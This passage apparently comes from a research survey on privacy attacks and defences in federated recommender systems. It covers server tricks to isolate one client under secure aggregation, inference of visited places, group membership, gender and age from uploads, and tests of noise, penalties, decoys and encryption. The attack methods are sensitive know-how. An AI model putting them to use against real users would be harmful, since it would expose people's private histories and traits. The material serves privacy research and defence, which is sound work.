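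Operators can also cheat by altering the weights or design of the model they send, or by interfering with training to make clients easier to tell apart. *Where Does This Data Come From?* describes an attack of the second kind, in which a malicious server tries to find out which client a given record came from. The attack clearly outperformed passive attacks across five federated learning algorithms, though the tests were on general federated learning rather than recommenders.

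### Getting around secure aggregation

Secure aggregation shows the operator only the sum of many uploads, so a passive operator can't run these searches on one person. An operator who controls the item features can still isolate one person's upload by sending that person items with normal or random features and everyone else items whose features are all zero. A weight that multiplies zero doesn't change in training, so the other clients contribute nothing and the sum is the target's update.

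Pham and colleagues simulated this on MQ2007 with four queries per user. The AUC was 1.00 whether there were 10 participants or 1,000. An operator could also target several people at once by giving each a separate block of features, with some loss of accuracy.

The attack did much worse when every client added noise before the aggregation, because the other clients' noise stays in the sum even if their updates are zero. For a linear ranker and a privacy budget of ε = 700 per client, the attack's AUC fell from 0.79 with 10 participants to 0.64 with 100 and 0.54 with 1,000. The operator could remove most of that noise by filling the round with fake clients that add none.

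These tests were all on learning to rank, and the trick does not directly apply to a recommender that trains item embeddings. In matrix factorisation, the gradient for an item embedding is (r̂ − r)u, so the other clients would still return non-zero gradients if the server sent them embeddings of zeros.

Pham and colleagues did test noise without aggregation on the recommender. The AUC scores for a single upload were:

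| Dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 20 | ε = 100 | ε = 500 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Steam-200K | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

At ε = 100 the formal guarantee is worthless, since it allows a result to be e^100 times as likely with one history as with another. The noise still stopped most of this attack on MovieLens users, but it gave less protection to Steam users, who have much shorter histories. Pham and colleagues put practical budgets for local differential privacy in the hundreds, and at those budgets the attack still works fairly well.

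### Places people have been

Items in a location recommender have positions on a map, which gives an attacker extra information. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a visited location inference attack (VLIA) that combines the embeddings of places with the distances between them. It can identify visited locations even when the federated recommender adds random noise, probably because noise in the upload doesn't change these distances. If the embeddings give weak evidence that someone visited three shops on one street, the shops' closeness makes all three guesses more credible.

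*Extracting Spatiotemporal Data from Gradients with Large Language Models* (2024) presents ST-GIA, a gradient inversion attack that reconstructs locations from the gradients of federated models. An improved version uses a language model to guide the search towards likely locations, which makes up for the attacker's lack of background knowledge about where the person goes.

### Finding the members of a group

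Some attackers may care less about one person's full history than about which users belong to a group, such as patients with a certain disease or supporters of a political movement. *Inferring Communities of Interest in Collaborative Learning-based Recommender Systems* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2023) introduces an attack for identifying the members of such groups.

The attacker picks a set of items typical of the group, such as hospitals, and calculates the average score that each user's uploaded model gives them. The attacker then ranks the users by that average and identifies the top K as the group. The attack doesn't require shadow models. To make models from different rounds comparable, the attacker keeps a running average of each user's uploads, in which the newest upload has a weight of 1%.

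If the user embedding stays on the device, the attacker can't compute scores from the upload alone. Instead, the attacker invents a user who likes exactly the chosen items, trains an embedding for that user, and combines it with the item embeddings from each client. The resulting scores reveal little about any single client, but the attacker only needs to compare clients with each other.

Belal and colleagues tried the attack on a federated location recommender built from Foursquare check-ins in New York, with health-related places as the target. It identified three users who made at least 68% of their daily visits to such places, compared with 6.7% for users overall. This is a single demonstration without an error rate. A hospital's staff would also have similar check-ins to its patients, though an insurer who confused the two could still do harm.

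They measured accuracy in a larger test, where each user's own history served in turn as the target set. The right answer was the 50 users whose histories overlapped with it most. The table gives the average share of those 50 that the attacker named, using a form of matrix factorisation, in the round where that average was highest:

| Dataset | Random choice | Server, all parameters shared | Server, user embedding private | One peer-to-peer neighbour |
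|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 5.3% | 57.4% | 39.4% | 14.6% |
| Foursquare, New York | 4.6% | 44.9% | 40.1% | 7.1% |
| Gowalla, New York | 7.0% | 57.3% | 41% | 11% |

The random rates here are 50 divided by the number of users. Belal and colleagues give lower rates for the two location datasets (3.6% and 5%), which makes the attack look somewhat stronger.

The column for private user embeddings is the most relevant to ordinary federated recommenders, which normally keep the user embedding on the device. Clients in that test also limited the changes to their item embeddings, but the attacker still found about 40% of each group. Smaller groups were not much safer. For groups of 10, the attack found 31%, compared with about 1% for random choice. Scores were lower with another recommendation model, PRME. When clients shared everything, the attack found 18.4% on Foursquare and 32% on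 Gowalla.

On MovieLens, with all parameters shared, the attack also did better than a simple membership test that looks for target items in each user's training data (57% against 36%). Members of a group need not have chosen the same items, only similar ones, so an attacker can place someone in a group without establishing that they chose any particular item.

### What other participants can see

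Belal and colleagues trained their peer-to-peer recommenders with gossip learning. Each user had three neighbours at a time to send a model to, and these neighbours changed periodically. A curious participant receives complete models from only some of the other users, and at different stages of training, which is why one neighbour does so much worse than a server. With PRME, a neighbour identified only 5.8% of the group on both location datasets, which is close to random choice.

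Users who collude can find more of the group. On MovieLens, the share they found rose from 14.6% to 24.8% when 5% of users pooled the models they received, and to 45% when 20% did. Keeping user embeddings private and limiting item changes cut the 45% to 16%. Without the running average, the same 20% of users would have found only 17.6% of the group, so most of the benefit of colluding depends on smoothing out the differences between rounds.

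A client of a central server sees only averaged changes to the model, which it can't trace to a person unless very few clients took part in the round. Private data may still be recoverable from the trained model. Cai, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Where Have You Been?*, built attacks that extract location data from trained place recommenders or test whether particular data were in the training set. The recommenders they attacked were not federated, but a federated recommender gives its trained model to every client.

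Clients could also supply the interaction data needed for CiCo-MIA, the collaborative attack in the survey by He and colleagues. One client has only its own history, but a group of users, or one person with many accounts, could assemble more. Fake accounts would also let an attacker influence training. Researchers have used such accounts against centralised recommenders to link decoy items with other people's private behaviour.

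### Which attackers are realistic?

| Attacker | Access needed | Could the victim notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Passive server | Individual uploads and the training settings | No |
| Server that alters items | The same, plus control of most or all item features | Sometimes, by checking the features or comparing them with other users' |
| Server that adds fake clients | Control over who takes part in a round | Only if someone outside verifies the participants |
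| Peer-to-peer neighbour | Membership of the network | No |
| Colluding neighbours | A sizeable share of the network | No |
| Client of a central server | The averaged model | No |

A commercial platform easily meets the requirements for a passive attack on individual uploads. It owns the catalogue, sets the training procedure and usually knows which items it showed to whom. It also prepares the item features and can have ordinary reasons to vary them between users, such as testing a new version. Pham and colleagues cite reports that Facebook, Amazon and Google manipulated feeds or search results. Those cases show that companies will change what users see for their own benefit, but not that any company has done so to attack a federated model.

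Users would find altered features hard to detect. A phone can check for zeros, which would expose the attack on secure aggregation, but random noise mixed with real values looks more natural. Phones could compare cryptographic fingerprints of the items they received, but they would have to do so without revealing which items they hold, and they would find no differences if the operator altered the items identically for everyone. Training on noise damages the model, but the operator can discard the affected updates. Even when Pham and colleagues kept them, attacking 20 to 40 users out of 100 lowered the quality of a linear ranker by only about 5 to 10%.

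A cheating platform that also writes the app has an easier option: it can ship a version that uploads the user's history directly. Federated learning protects against this only if outsiders can inspect the app. The passive attack requires much less, because an employee or intruder who copies the stored uploads and matching models could run it without changing anything on the user's phone.

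## How are gender, age and other attributes inferred from updates?

An operator who knows what people watched can often guess things they never told the service, because tastes differ somewhat between men and women, or between students and pensioners. Each choice is weak evidence, but several together can be much stronger. Suppose that half of a service's users are women, and that 30% of the women and 20% of the men have watched each of five films. A user who has watched one of these films has a 60% probability of being a woman. For a user who has watched all five, the odds are 1.5⁵ to 1, or about 88%, if the choices are independent. Real choices are correlated, so the true probability would be lower.

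A recommender's embeddings absorb users' traits even if nobody gives the system personal details. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) explain in *RAID* that this happens because traits correlate with choices. They studied centralised recommenders, and they list gender, location, sexual orientation and political views among the attributes attackers try to infer.

To infer traits such as gender or age in a federated system, the operator needs some users whose traits it already knows, perhaps because they filled in a profile or shared the information for a discount. It trains a classifier to predict the trait from these users' updates, then applies the classifier to everyone else. The operator may therefore be able to infer a user's age even if she withholds it, because other users have disclosed theirs.

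### The first attack

Zhang, Yuan and Yin (2022), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks*, were, to their knowledge, the first to analyse this threat in federated recommenders. Their honest-but-curious server can store a client's parameters Θ from any round. It compares the parameters before and after training,

ΔΘ = (Θ before − Θ after) / step size,

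and treats the result as a gradient. The classifier is a small neural network with hidden layers of 100 and 30 units. It takes all of ΔΘ as one long list of numbers and returns a probability for each possible value of the trait.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on two MovieLens datasets, with 943 and 6,039 users. The targets were gender and age, with age divided into three groups. When the attacker knew the traits of 10% of users, the F1 scores for gender were 0.677 on the smaller dataset and 0.684 on the larger one. For age, they were 0.528 and 0.522.

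These scores beat random guessing, the only baseline in the paper. But about 71% of MovieLens users are men, so an attacker who always answers "man" is right about 71% of the time. Zhang and colleagues don't say which version of the F1 score they used. If they counted every user equally, F1 equals accuracy, and the attack did worse than always answering "man". If they averaged separate scores for men and women, always answering "man" would score only about 0.42, and the attack was clearly informative.

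Later tests have clearer baselines. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *FedAU2*, used equal numbers of men and women and measured balanced accuracy, the average share of each group that the attacker classifies correctly. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, in *Privacy-Aware Representation Decoupling in Federated Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks*, used the AUC for gender, which is 0.5 for guessing whatever the mix of users. Both teams gave the attacker the traits of 20% of users. Their results for Fed-NCF without a defence were:

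| Trait and measure | Without an attack | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced accuracy (Li) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Gender, AUC (Zhao) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Age in three groups, balanced accuracy (Li) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Occupation, accuracy (Zhao) | 0.21 and 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Zhang and colleagues had left occupation out because an earlier attack on a centralised recommender could not infer it. The baseline for occupation is the share of users in the most common of 21 occupations in each dataset. The newer attack did noticeably better than this baseline on the larger dataset.

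Li and colleagues gave their attacker the user embedding, which the server doesn't receive in an ordinary federated recommender. Zhao and colleagues gave theirs the average of the uploaded embeddings of the user's positive items, assuming that the server had already identified those items. The shadow-model and RAIFLE attacks make that assumption plausible. However, Zhao and colleagues' general description of the attack also includes the user embedding, and it is unclear whether they used it against Fed-NCF, where it stays on the device.

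### Which part of the model gives most away?

Zhang and colleagues also ran their classifier on each part of the upload separately. The user part leaked the most. The neural scoring layers leaked information too. The first leaked more than the last, probably because it works directly on the user and item embeddings. Combining the layers hardly helped the classifier.

The result for the user part depends on an unusual design, in which the client calculates the user embedding from a list of facts x instead of learning it separately. The list includes the user's gender, age group and occupation, along with statistics such as the share of five-star ratings. A shared matrix E turns x into the starting point for the embedding, z = Ex, and the client uploads its updated copy of E.

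This upload contains the facts almost openly. In ordinary gradient descent, every step changes column j of the matrix by a multiple of x_j, and x stays the same throughout training. The total change in each column is therefore x_j times one common vector. For a woman who gave five stars to 30% of her films, part of the upload might look like this:

| Column of E | Entry in x | Change in the column |
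|---|---|---|
| Man | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Woman | 1 | (0.020, −0.010) |
| Share of five-star ratings | 0.3 | (0.006, −0.003) |

The operator can see that the "man" column has not changed. Since the entry for "woman" is exactly 1, the "woman" column gives the common vector, and dividing the other columns by it recovers the rest of the list. If the system worked as the published equations describe, the operator could read gender without a classifier or any labelled users. The classifier seems to have missed this, since its F1 was 0.677. It had only about 94 users from whom to learn which few of the many numbers mattered.

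Most federated recommenders have no such matrix, so the operator has to work from the item embeddings and the scoring network.

### Leakage during training

Zhang and colleagues attacked only well-trained models, so their results do not show when the leak appears. The best evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who stopped training Fed-NCF early. On MovieLens-1M, the recommender then found 22% fewer of the items that users went on to choose, but the AUC for inferring gender fell only from 0.825 to 0.807, and the accuracy for inferring age from 0.703 to 0.682. Much of the information about these traits is evidently present well before the recommender reaches its best quality. Gradient inversion, by contrast, works best early in training.

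### Noise for the weakest parts

Zhang and colleagues proposed APM, a defence that adds more noise to the parts of the model that leak more. The client limits each parameter to the range from −0.5 to 0.5 and adds random noise with a scale of 1/ε, where ε is the privacy budget. They set ε to 30 for the user part, 40 and 50 for the two neural layers, and 60 for the item part. Each budget covers a single parameter and is already far too large to give a useful privacy guarantee, so APM has to be judged by how well it resists attacks.

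The noise settings also contradict the paper's own formula, which ranks the item part as the second most vulnerable even though that part received the least noise. Ordinary federated recommenders always upload the item part.

On MovieLens-100K, APM reduced the attacker's F1 from 0.677 to 0.559 for gender and from 0.528 to 0.429 for age. The attacker trained on updates from the defended system. Zhang and colleagues also tried three other classifiers. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each user according to the most similar updates, still scored 0.613 for gender. Because an attacker can try several methods and keep the best, 0.613 is a fairer measure of the defence than 0.559. The tests also used one update per user, and an operator who averaged several uploads from the same person could remove some of the noise.

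On Fed-NCF, the effect on gender was smaller. The F1 fell from 0.651 to 0.620 on MovieLens-100K and from 0.676 to 0.658 on MovieLens-1M. The cost in recommendation quality was also small, at about 3%. Zhao and colleagues found a much higher cost when they tested APM on Fed-NCF under different training settings:

| Defence on MovieLens-1M | Gender, AUC | Age, accuracy | Occupation, accuracy | Recall@10 |
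|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.825 | 0.703 | 0.195 | 0.169 |
| Early stopping | 0.807 | 0.682 | 0.189 | 0.132 |
| APM | 0.799 | 0.677 | 0.186 | 0.130 |
| UC-FedRec | 0.767 | 0.664 | 0.176 | 0.164 |
| PARD | 0.737 | 0.617 | 0.169 | 0.181 |

Recall@10 is the share of withheld items that appear among a user's top ten recommendations. Zhao and colleagues chose the stopping point so that the early-stopped model would recommend about as well as APM, and the two gave nearly the same protection. In this test, most of APM's benefit could have come from training a worse recommender.

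### Filters based on consent

Some users don't mind revealing their age but would rather hide their gender. Hu and Song (2023), in *User Consented Federated Recommender System Against Personalized Attribute Inference Attack*, designed UC-FedRec to let each user choose which traits to disclose. It filters out the others by training the user embedding until simulated attackers predict them poorly. The simulated attackers learn from users who have disclosed the trait, so the defence needs the same kind of labelled data as the attack.

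In tests by Zhao and colleagues, UC-FedRec protected MovieLens-1M users better than APM did and reduced recall by only about 3%, but attackers could still infer gender with an AUC of 0.767. The results were weaker on MovieLens-100K, where the AUC fell only from 0.735 to 0.726 with Fed-NCF and rose from 0.697 to 0.724 with a graph-based recommender. Zhao and colleagues attribute this weakness to the item embeddings, which UC-FedRec doesn't filter. They had also tuned it to recommend about as well as the undefended system, so stronger settings might give more protection.

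Their defence, PARD, divides the user embedding in two. Training removes traits from one half and concentrates them in the other. The client uploads the first half along with filtered item embeddings, and keeps the second half on the device with the scoring network. The recommender can still use the trait-related half locally, and recall improved. An attacker could still infer gender from the uploads with an AUC of 0.737 on MovieLens-1M. On data from the shopping site Taobao, the gender AUC was 0.44. Zhao and colleagues count this as better protection than an AUC of 0.5, which is equivalent to random guessing, but an attacker who reversed the predictions would get 0.56.

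### Unlearning a trait

Wu, Jiang and Hu (2025), in *Aegis*, remove traits after training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had studied this approach in centralised systems in *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems*. These methods typically adjust the embeddings until those of, say, men and women have similar distributions. A client with one user can't make that comparison, and Li and colleagues say Aegis needs clients that each hold data from many people. Post-training unlearning also can't affect uploads the operator already stored during training.

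FedAU2, by Li and colleagues, works with one user per client and removes a trait such as gender or age from the user embedding during training. Each client trains a small classifier to predict the trait from the embedding, and adjusts the embedding to make the prediction worse. The client skips this adjustment when the classifier is already wrong, which makes training more stable.

The classifier can't learn from one person, so clients also share its updates, and these create a new leak. For each possible value i of the trait, the gradient in the classifier's last layer is

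(ŷ_i − y_i) h,

where ŷ_i is the predicted probability, y_i is 1 for the true value and 0 for the others, and h is the input to the layer. The number in brackets is negative only for the true value, just as r̂ − r is negative only for watched films. If the classifier gives a woman a 60% chance of being a man, the gradient is 0.6h for "man" and −0.6h for "woman".

Li and colleagues tested this leak on MovieLens-1M with FedVAE, a recommender that compresses a user's history and reconstructs it. An attack on the classifier's gradients identified gender with up to 90% accuracy. A classifier with access to the undefended user embeddings, which the server would not normally have, reached 72%. Plain adversarial training would therefore have made gender much easier to infer than it was with no defence.

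FedAU2 multiplies values inside the classifier by random numbers, which cut the accuracy of the gradient attack to 58%. The attack used only each user's latest stored gradient. Because the random numbers average one, an operator who combined gradients from many rounds might infer attributes more accurately.

FedAU2 was very effective against attacks on the user embedding. The results for Fed-NCF were:

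| Dataset and trait | Balanced accuracy: no defence | APM | FedAU2 | Hit ratio: no defence | APM | FedAU2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, gender | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| MovieLens-1M, gender | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Last.fm, gender | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| MovieLens-1M, age | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

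The hit ratio is the share of users whose withheld item appears in their top ten. Across all tests, FedAU2 reduced another measure of ranking quality by 4.5% on average, compared with 20% for APM. FedAU2 was less effective on FedRAP, a recommender that stores personal adjustments to every item. The attack on gender still reached 0.63 with FedRAP on MovieLens-1M.

The attacker was again trained on some users and tested on others, but Li and colleagues used only one type of classifier, with the same hidden-layer size as the one inside FedAU2. A different type might find patterns that both classifiers miss. More importantly, they did not test whether a server could infer traits from the item embeddings, which clients still upload.

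### Traits that nobody protected

An unlearning method needs labels for the trait it removes. Li and colleagues trained separate versions of FedAU2 for gender and age, but did not report how well an attacker could infer age after the system had removed gender. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *LEGO* that removing one trait at a time is not enough when users have several to protect or change their minds about which ones to protect.

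Nobody has tested these defences on political views or sexual orientation, because the datasets contain no labels for them. An operator who later acquired such labels could train a new classifier on old uploads. Noise has an advantage here because it doesn't require knowing the trait in advance. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, though, APM only reduced the accuracy of inferring occupation on MovieLens-1M from 0.195 to 0.186.

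### Taste or protocol?

These results reflect two problems. The first is that anyone who has a person's history can infer traits from it, whether or not the recommender is federated. The second arises when the protocol gives the server that history, or something equivalent, or reveals a trait directly. The feature matrix of Zhang and colleagues and the classifier gradients in FedAU2 leak traits directly, which a designer can prevent by keeping those parameters on the device or hiding individual uploads.

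Unlearning protects a trait from the server operator only if something else protects the user's interactions. FedAU2 can remove gender from a user embedding, but it doesn't change which films the user has watched. If the operator recovers the list of films from the item updates, it can train a classifier on that list to infer gender without the embedding.

Researchers could measure how much the protocol contributes to attribute leakage by giving one classifier the uploads and another the same users' true histories. If the two did equally well, the uploads would reveal as much about the trait as the raw data that federated learning is supposed to keep private. Zhang, Zhao, Li and their colleagues compared defended uploads with undefended ones, so their scores do not separate the protocol's contribution from how well the histories themselves predict the trait.

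Feng and colleagues note that an attacker can infer traits from recommendation results as well as from model parameters. Hiding every upload would therefore not prevent all inference. For example, if a phone asks the service for the cover images of its top ten films, the operator learns something about the user's taste without seeing any updates.

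## How well do noise, encryption and other defences protect shared updates?

A client that has to upload item embeddings can make them harder to read by adding noise, changing them less during training, mixing in false entries, or encrypting them so that the server learns only a total. Each method works against only some attackers, and most reduce accuracy, increase computing time, or do both.

### Noise on each upload

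In the simplest defence, the client trains as usual and adds a random number to every parameter before uploading. Yuan and colleagues tested this with Gaussian noise of scale λ against their shadow-model attack. They measured recommendation quality by the hit ratio for the top ten, Hit@10. Each cell gives the attack's F1 score and then Hit@10:

| Target | No noise | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
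|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-NCF, MovieLens-100K | 0.593 / 0.369 | 0.547 / 0.331 | 0.395 / 0.296 | 0.252 / 0.170 |
| Fed-NCF, Steam-200K | 0.671 / 0.665 | 0.601 / 0.590 | 0.333 / 0.452 | 0.220 / 0.222 |
| Fed-NCF, Amazon | 0.652 / 0.218 | 0.626 / 0.198 | 0.293 / 0.151 | 0.213 / 0.122 |
| Fed-LightGCN, MovieLens-100K | 0.390 / 0.407 | 0.379 / 0.392 | 0.282 / 0.366 | 0.236 / 0.314 |
| Fed-LightGCN, Steam-200K | 0.601 / 0.694 | 0.569 / 0.696 | 0.339 / 0.689 | 0.219 / 0.512 |
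| Fed-LightGCN, Amazon | 0.433 / 0.180 | 0.348 / 0.172 | 0.264 / 0.172 | 0.221 / 0.156 |

On Fed-NCF with MovieLens-100K, only the strongest noise brings the attack's F1 (0.252) close to the score for random guessing (about 0.20). That noise also lowers Hit@10 from 0.369 to 0.170, so the recommender finds fewer than half as many of the withheld films. The weakest noise hardly affects the attack but still lowers the hit ratio by a tenth.

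On Steam-200K, noise of scale 0.01 cut the attack's F1 against Fed-LightGCN from 0.601 to 0.339 and barely reduced recommendation accuracy. Yuan and colleagues conclude that noise doesn't work unless it badly damages the recommendations, which is fair for Fed-NCF but too strong for Fed-LightGCN.

### From noise to a guarantee

The noise scale λ does not determine ε by itself. Noise of scale 0.1 hides a change of 0.01 in an embedding well, but barely hides a change of 10. Because nothing limits how far a user's history can move an embedding, no finite ε holds for every pair of histories.

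The usual remedy is clipping. The client measures the length of its whole update and, if that exceeds a limit C, scales the update down to C. Any two clipped updates are then at most 2C apart, and for ε up to 1 the client can calculate the noise it needs from

σ = (2C / ε) × √(2 ln(1.25 / δ)).

With a clipping limit of C = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, the noise has a standard deviation σ of about 10.6. An average MovieLens-100K client changes 530 embeddings of 64 numbers each, or 33,920 numbers in total. Because clipping limits the length of the whole update to 1, a typical number in it is at most about 0.005, roughly 2,000 times smaller than the noise. Averaging over n clients reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so it would take about four million clients to make the noise as small as a typical number in the update.

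The client also has to add noise to embeddings it never trained, because if it sends noisy embeddings for only the 530 films it used, the server can still see which films those were. Sending embeddings for all 1,682 films hides this but more than triples the size of the upload. The privacy guarantee covers a single upload, and under the simplest accounting rule the ε values of successive uploads add up, so ten uploads at ε = 1 give a total ε of 10.

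Early systems often left out these steps. *Privacy-Preserving News Recommendation Model Learning* (2020) describes a federated news recommender that adds Laplace noise to its gradients and performs about as well as competing methods. *PrivateRec* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists it among systems that reduce the privacy risk but give no theoretical guarantee.

Results from centralised recommenders look much better, but they depend on trusting one party with all the data. Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, trained four types of recommender with clipped gradients and calibrated noise. The neural model lost less than 10% of its ranking accuracy at ε of about 1. Matrix factorisation lost more, and an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs each user's history, lost the most. In this study, the trusted party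 adds noise once to each batch. If 100 clients each added the same amount to their own uploads, the sum would contain ten times as much noise.

Parsarad and Wagner also tested adding noise to the interaction history itself, which a phone could do before training. The client keeps each true interaction with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and adds each untouched item as a false positive with probability 1 / (e^ε + 1). At ε = 1, an average MovieLens-100K user would keep about 78 of 106 films and gain about 424 false ones. At ε = 5, the user would keep 105 and gain about 11, but the protection for each film would be much weaker. If the client reuses the same altered history in every round, later uploads use no more of the privacy budget, because nothing computed from that history can reveal more than it contains.

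Another way to preserve accuracy is to share fewer numbers, so that fewer need added noise. *Federated Recommendation with Additive Personalization* (2023) describes FedRAP, in which each device sums private and shared item embeddings and adds noise only to the shared ones. Recommendation quality still fell, though by the designers' account less than it would with noise on every item embedding.

### A penalty on changing the item embeddings

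Yuan and colleagues' own defence makes the item embeddings carry less information in the first place. Each client adds a term to its training loss,

L = L_rec + μ‖V_client − V_server‖,

where L_rec is the ordinary loss, V_server is the set of item embeddings the client received and V_client is the set it will send back. The further the item embeddings move, the higher the loss, so the client learns more through its user embedding, which stays on the device. On Fed-NCF with MovieLens-100K, a penalty of μ = 0.1 cut the average movement of the item embeddings from 0.609 to 0.003, and the user embeddings moved nearly six times as far as before.

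The scores are again F1 and then Hit@10:

| Target | No penalty | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.4 | μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-NCF, MovieLens-100K | 0.593 / 0.369 | 0.264 / 0.361 | 0.214 / 0.374 | 0.215 / 0.353 |
| Fed-NCF, Steam-200K | 0.671 / 0.665 | 0.389 / 0.601 | 0.267 / 0.601 | 0.206 / 0.596 |
| Fed-NCF, Amazon | 0.652 / 0.218 | 0.476 / 0.214 | 0.337 / 0.213 | 0.324 / 0.212 |
| Fed-LightGCN, MovieLens-100K | 0.390 / 0.407 | 0.213 / 0.408 | 0.189 / 0.389 | 0.174 / 0.387 |
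| Fed-LightGCN, Steam-200K | 0.601 / 0.694 | 0.473 / 0.658 | 0.462 / 0.583 | 0.225 / 0.547 |
| Fed-LightGCN, Amazon | 0.433 / 0.180 | 0.228 / 0.192 | 0.285 / 0.182 | 0.331 / 0.162 |

On Fed-NCF with MovieLens-100K, the defence at μ = 0.4 reduces the attack's score to 0.214, about the level of guessing. Recommendation quality, measured by Hit@10, is slightly higher than without a defence.

Yuan and colleagues write that the penalty reduces the attack to random guessing "in all cases", but their results contradict this. With Fed-NCF on Amazon, the attack's F1 score never fell below 0.308 at any penalty strength they tried. With Fed-LightGCN on Steam-200K, only the strongest penalty worked, and it reduced the hit ratio by a fifth. Weak noise did better there than a moderate penalty. With Fed-LightGCN on Amazon, the attack improved as the penalty grew, so a designer can't assume that a stronger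 setting is safer.

The penalty on embedding changes was not tested against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could add the same penalty to its shadow models, so that their embeddings change as little as the real client's. The penalty makes the changes smaller, but the server receives their exact values and can still use them. The penalty has no effect on a client that takes only one training step, because the embeddings have not yet moved when the client calculates the gradient.

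### Decoy items

FedRec, a 2020 system for recommenders trained on star ratings, uses decoys to hide which items a user rated. According to *A Survey on Federated Recommendation Systems* (2023), the client picks some unrated items at random, gives them made-up ratings and trains on them alongside the real ones. Mi and colleagues say that federated recommenders have widely adopted this kind of sampling.

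Decoys add items to the upload but don't change the gradients of the items the user did rate. The operator can therefore still use Chai and colleagues' calculation to recover those ratings from two successive uploads. The calculation may also expose the decoys. In one version of FedRec, each decoy's made-up rating is the user's average. If someone gave Film A five stars and Film B two, the operator would recover ratings of 5 and 2 for the two rated films and 3.5 for every decoy. In another version, the client later switches to using the model's predictions as the made-up ratings. The closer a made-up rating is to the current prediction, the smaller the decoy's error and gradient, which also sets it apart.

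If the client draws new decoys each round, the operator can also look for the items that keep coming back, as with sampled negatives.

Two later systems try to recover the accuracy that recommendations lose because of the false ratings. FedRec++ asks some users to act as denoising clients, which collect the decoys' gradients from the other clients and give the server a total to subtract. This restores the lost accuracy, but a denoising client that colludes with the server can help it separate the decoys from the real items. *FedRec+* (2023) instead proposes choosing decoys that resemble the items the user rated, so that the made-up ratings are closer to the truth. Similar decoys hide less about the user's taste. If someone who watches horror films gets horror films as decoys, the operator may not know which ones the person saw, but it can still tell that they like horror.

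### Encrypting the updates

Chai and colleagues responded to the rating leak with FedMF, a system that uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on numbers it can't read. In the Paillier scheme they used, multiplying the encrypted forms of 3 and 5 gives the encrypted form of their sum, 8.

1. One user's device generates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a secret key, which only users receive.
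2. The server encrypts the item embeddings with the public key.
3. Each client downloads and decrypts them, trains, and uploads encrypted gradients.
4. The server subtracts the encrypted gradients from the encrypted embeddings without decrypting either.

Encryption doesn't change the resulting model, so accuracy doesn't suffer, but it takes more time. Chai and colleagues tested two versions with 610 MovieLens users. In the first, clients upload gradients only for the films they rated, so the server can see which films those are. In the second, they also upload encrypted zeros for all the other films, which hides which ones they rated.

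| Films | Seconds per pass, rated films only | Seconds per pass, all films |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34 | 91 |
| 320 | 141 | 726 |
| 2,560 | 335 | 5,786 |

In the version that hides which films each user rated, one pass over all users took 96 minutes with 2,560 films. The time grows in proportion to the number of films, so the dataset's full 9,724 would take about six hours per pass, and training needs many passes. These times come from a single six-core computer in 2019. The server's arithmetic took about 95% of the time, so better hardware would help a lot. The uploads are also large, at around 80 MB for 2,560 films, and the 1,024-bit keys were shorter than current standards recommend. As a compromise, Chai and colleagues suggested uploading gradients for somewhat more films than the user rated, in effect adding decoys.

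The weakest point of the encryption is the secret key that all users share. Chai and colleagues assume that all users are honest and that none works with the server. But a server operator who installs the app and joins as an ordinary user receives the key and can decrypt everyone's gradients, so the two-upload calculation works again.

*Practical and Secure Federated Recommendation with Personalized Masks* (2021) tries to avoid the overhead of encryption and the accuracy loss from noise. It applies a personal mask to each user's data and adjusts secure aggregation according to how well the masks already protect different users.

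### What a sum still reveals

Secure aggregation doesn't need a shared key, but the summed update hides each person's contribution better when more people in the round trained on the same items.

On MovieLens-100K, a client trains on nearly a third of the catalogue, so in a round of 100 clients the sum for a typical film combines about 31 people's changes. Amazon users train on only 40 of 5,970 items (8 purchases and 32 negatives). If they chose items uniformly at random, about 70% of the items trained on in a round of 100 clients would be trained on by only one client, and the sum for each of those items would be that person's exact change.

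The server doesn't know whose change it is, but it may be able to tell which changes belong together. After a single training step in matrix factorisation, each client's gradients lie along one line. An operator could therefore take the items that only one client changed, group them by direction, and recover about half of each client's list, with the purchases separated from the negatives. The operator would then have a partial purchase history without a name, and a public review of one of the products might identify the client. This estimate is calculated and was not measured in an attack. Real purchases cluster on popular items, which hides them better, and longer training or a neural network would make the gradients harder to group. Still, secure aggregation protects unusual choices least, and these are often the sensitive ones.

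A dishonest operator can also isolate a target by adding fake clients or, in learning to rank, by sending everyone else blank item features. Secure aggregation can't help once training is over, as Liu, Wang and colleagues point out. Each user's request for recommendations is sent alone, so there is nothing to combine it with.

Combining aggregation with noise solves part of the problem. If 100 clients each add independent noise with a tenth of the required standard deviation, their total has the required amount, and the server never sees the less protected individual uploads. This needs far less noise than making each upload safe by itself, but it assumes that most clients add their share.

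### Hiding which embeddings a phone reads

Encrypted uploads don't hide which embeddings a phone downloads. *FEDORA* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) considers tables of up to 250 million 256-byte embeddings (64 GB), where a phone can download only the few it needs. Protected server hardware can encrypt memory, but the server's operator can still see which addresses the program reads.

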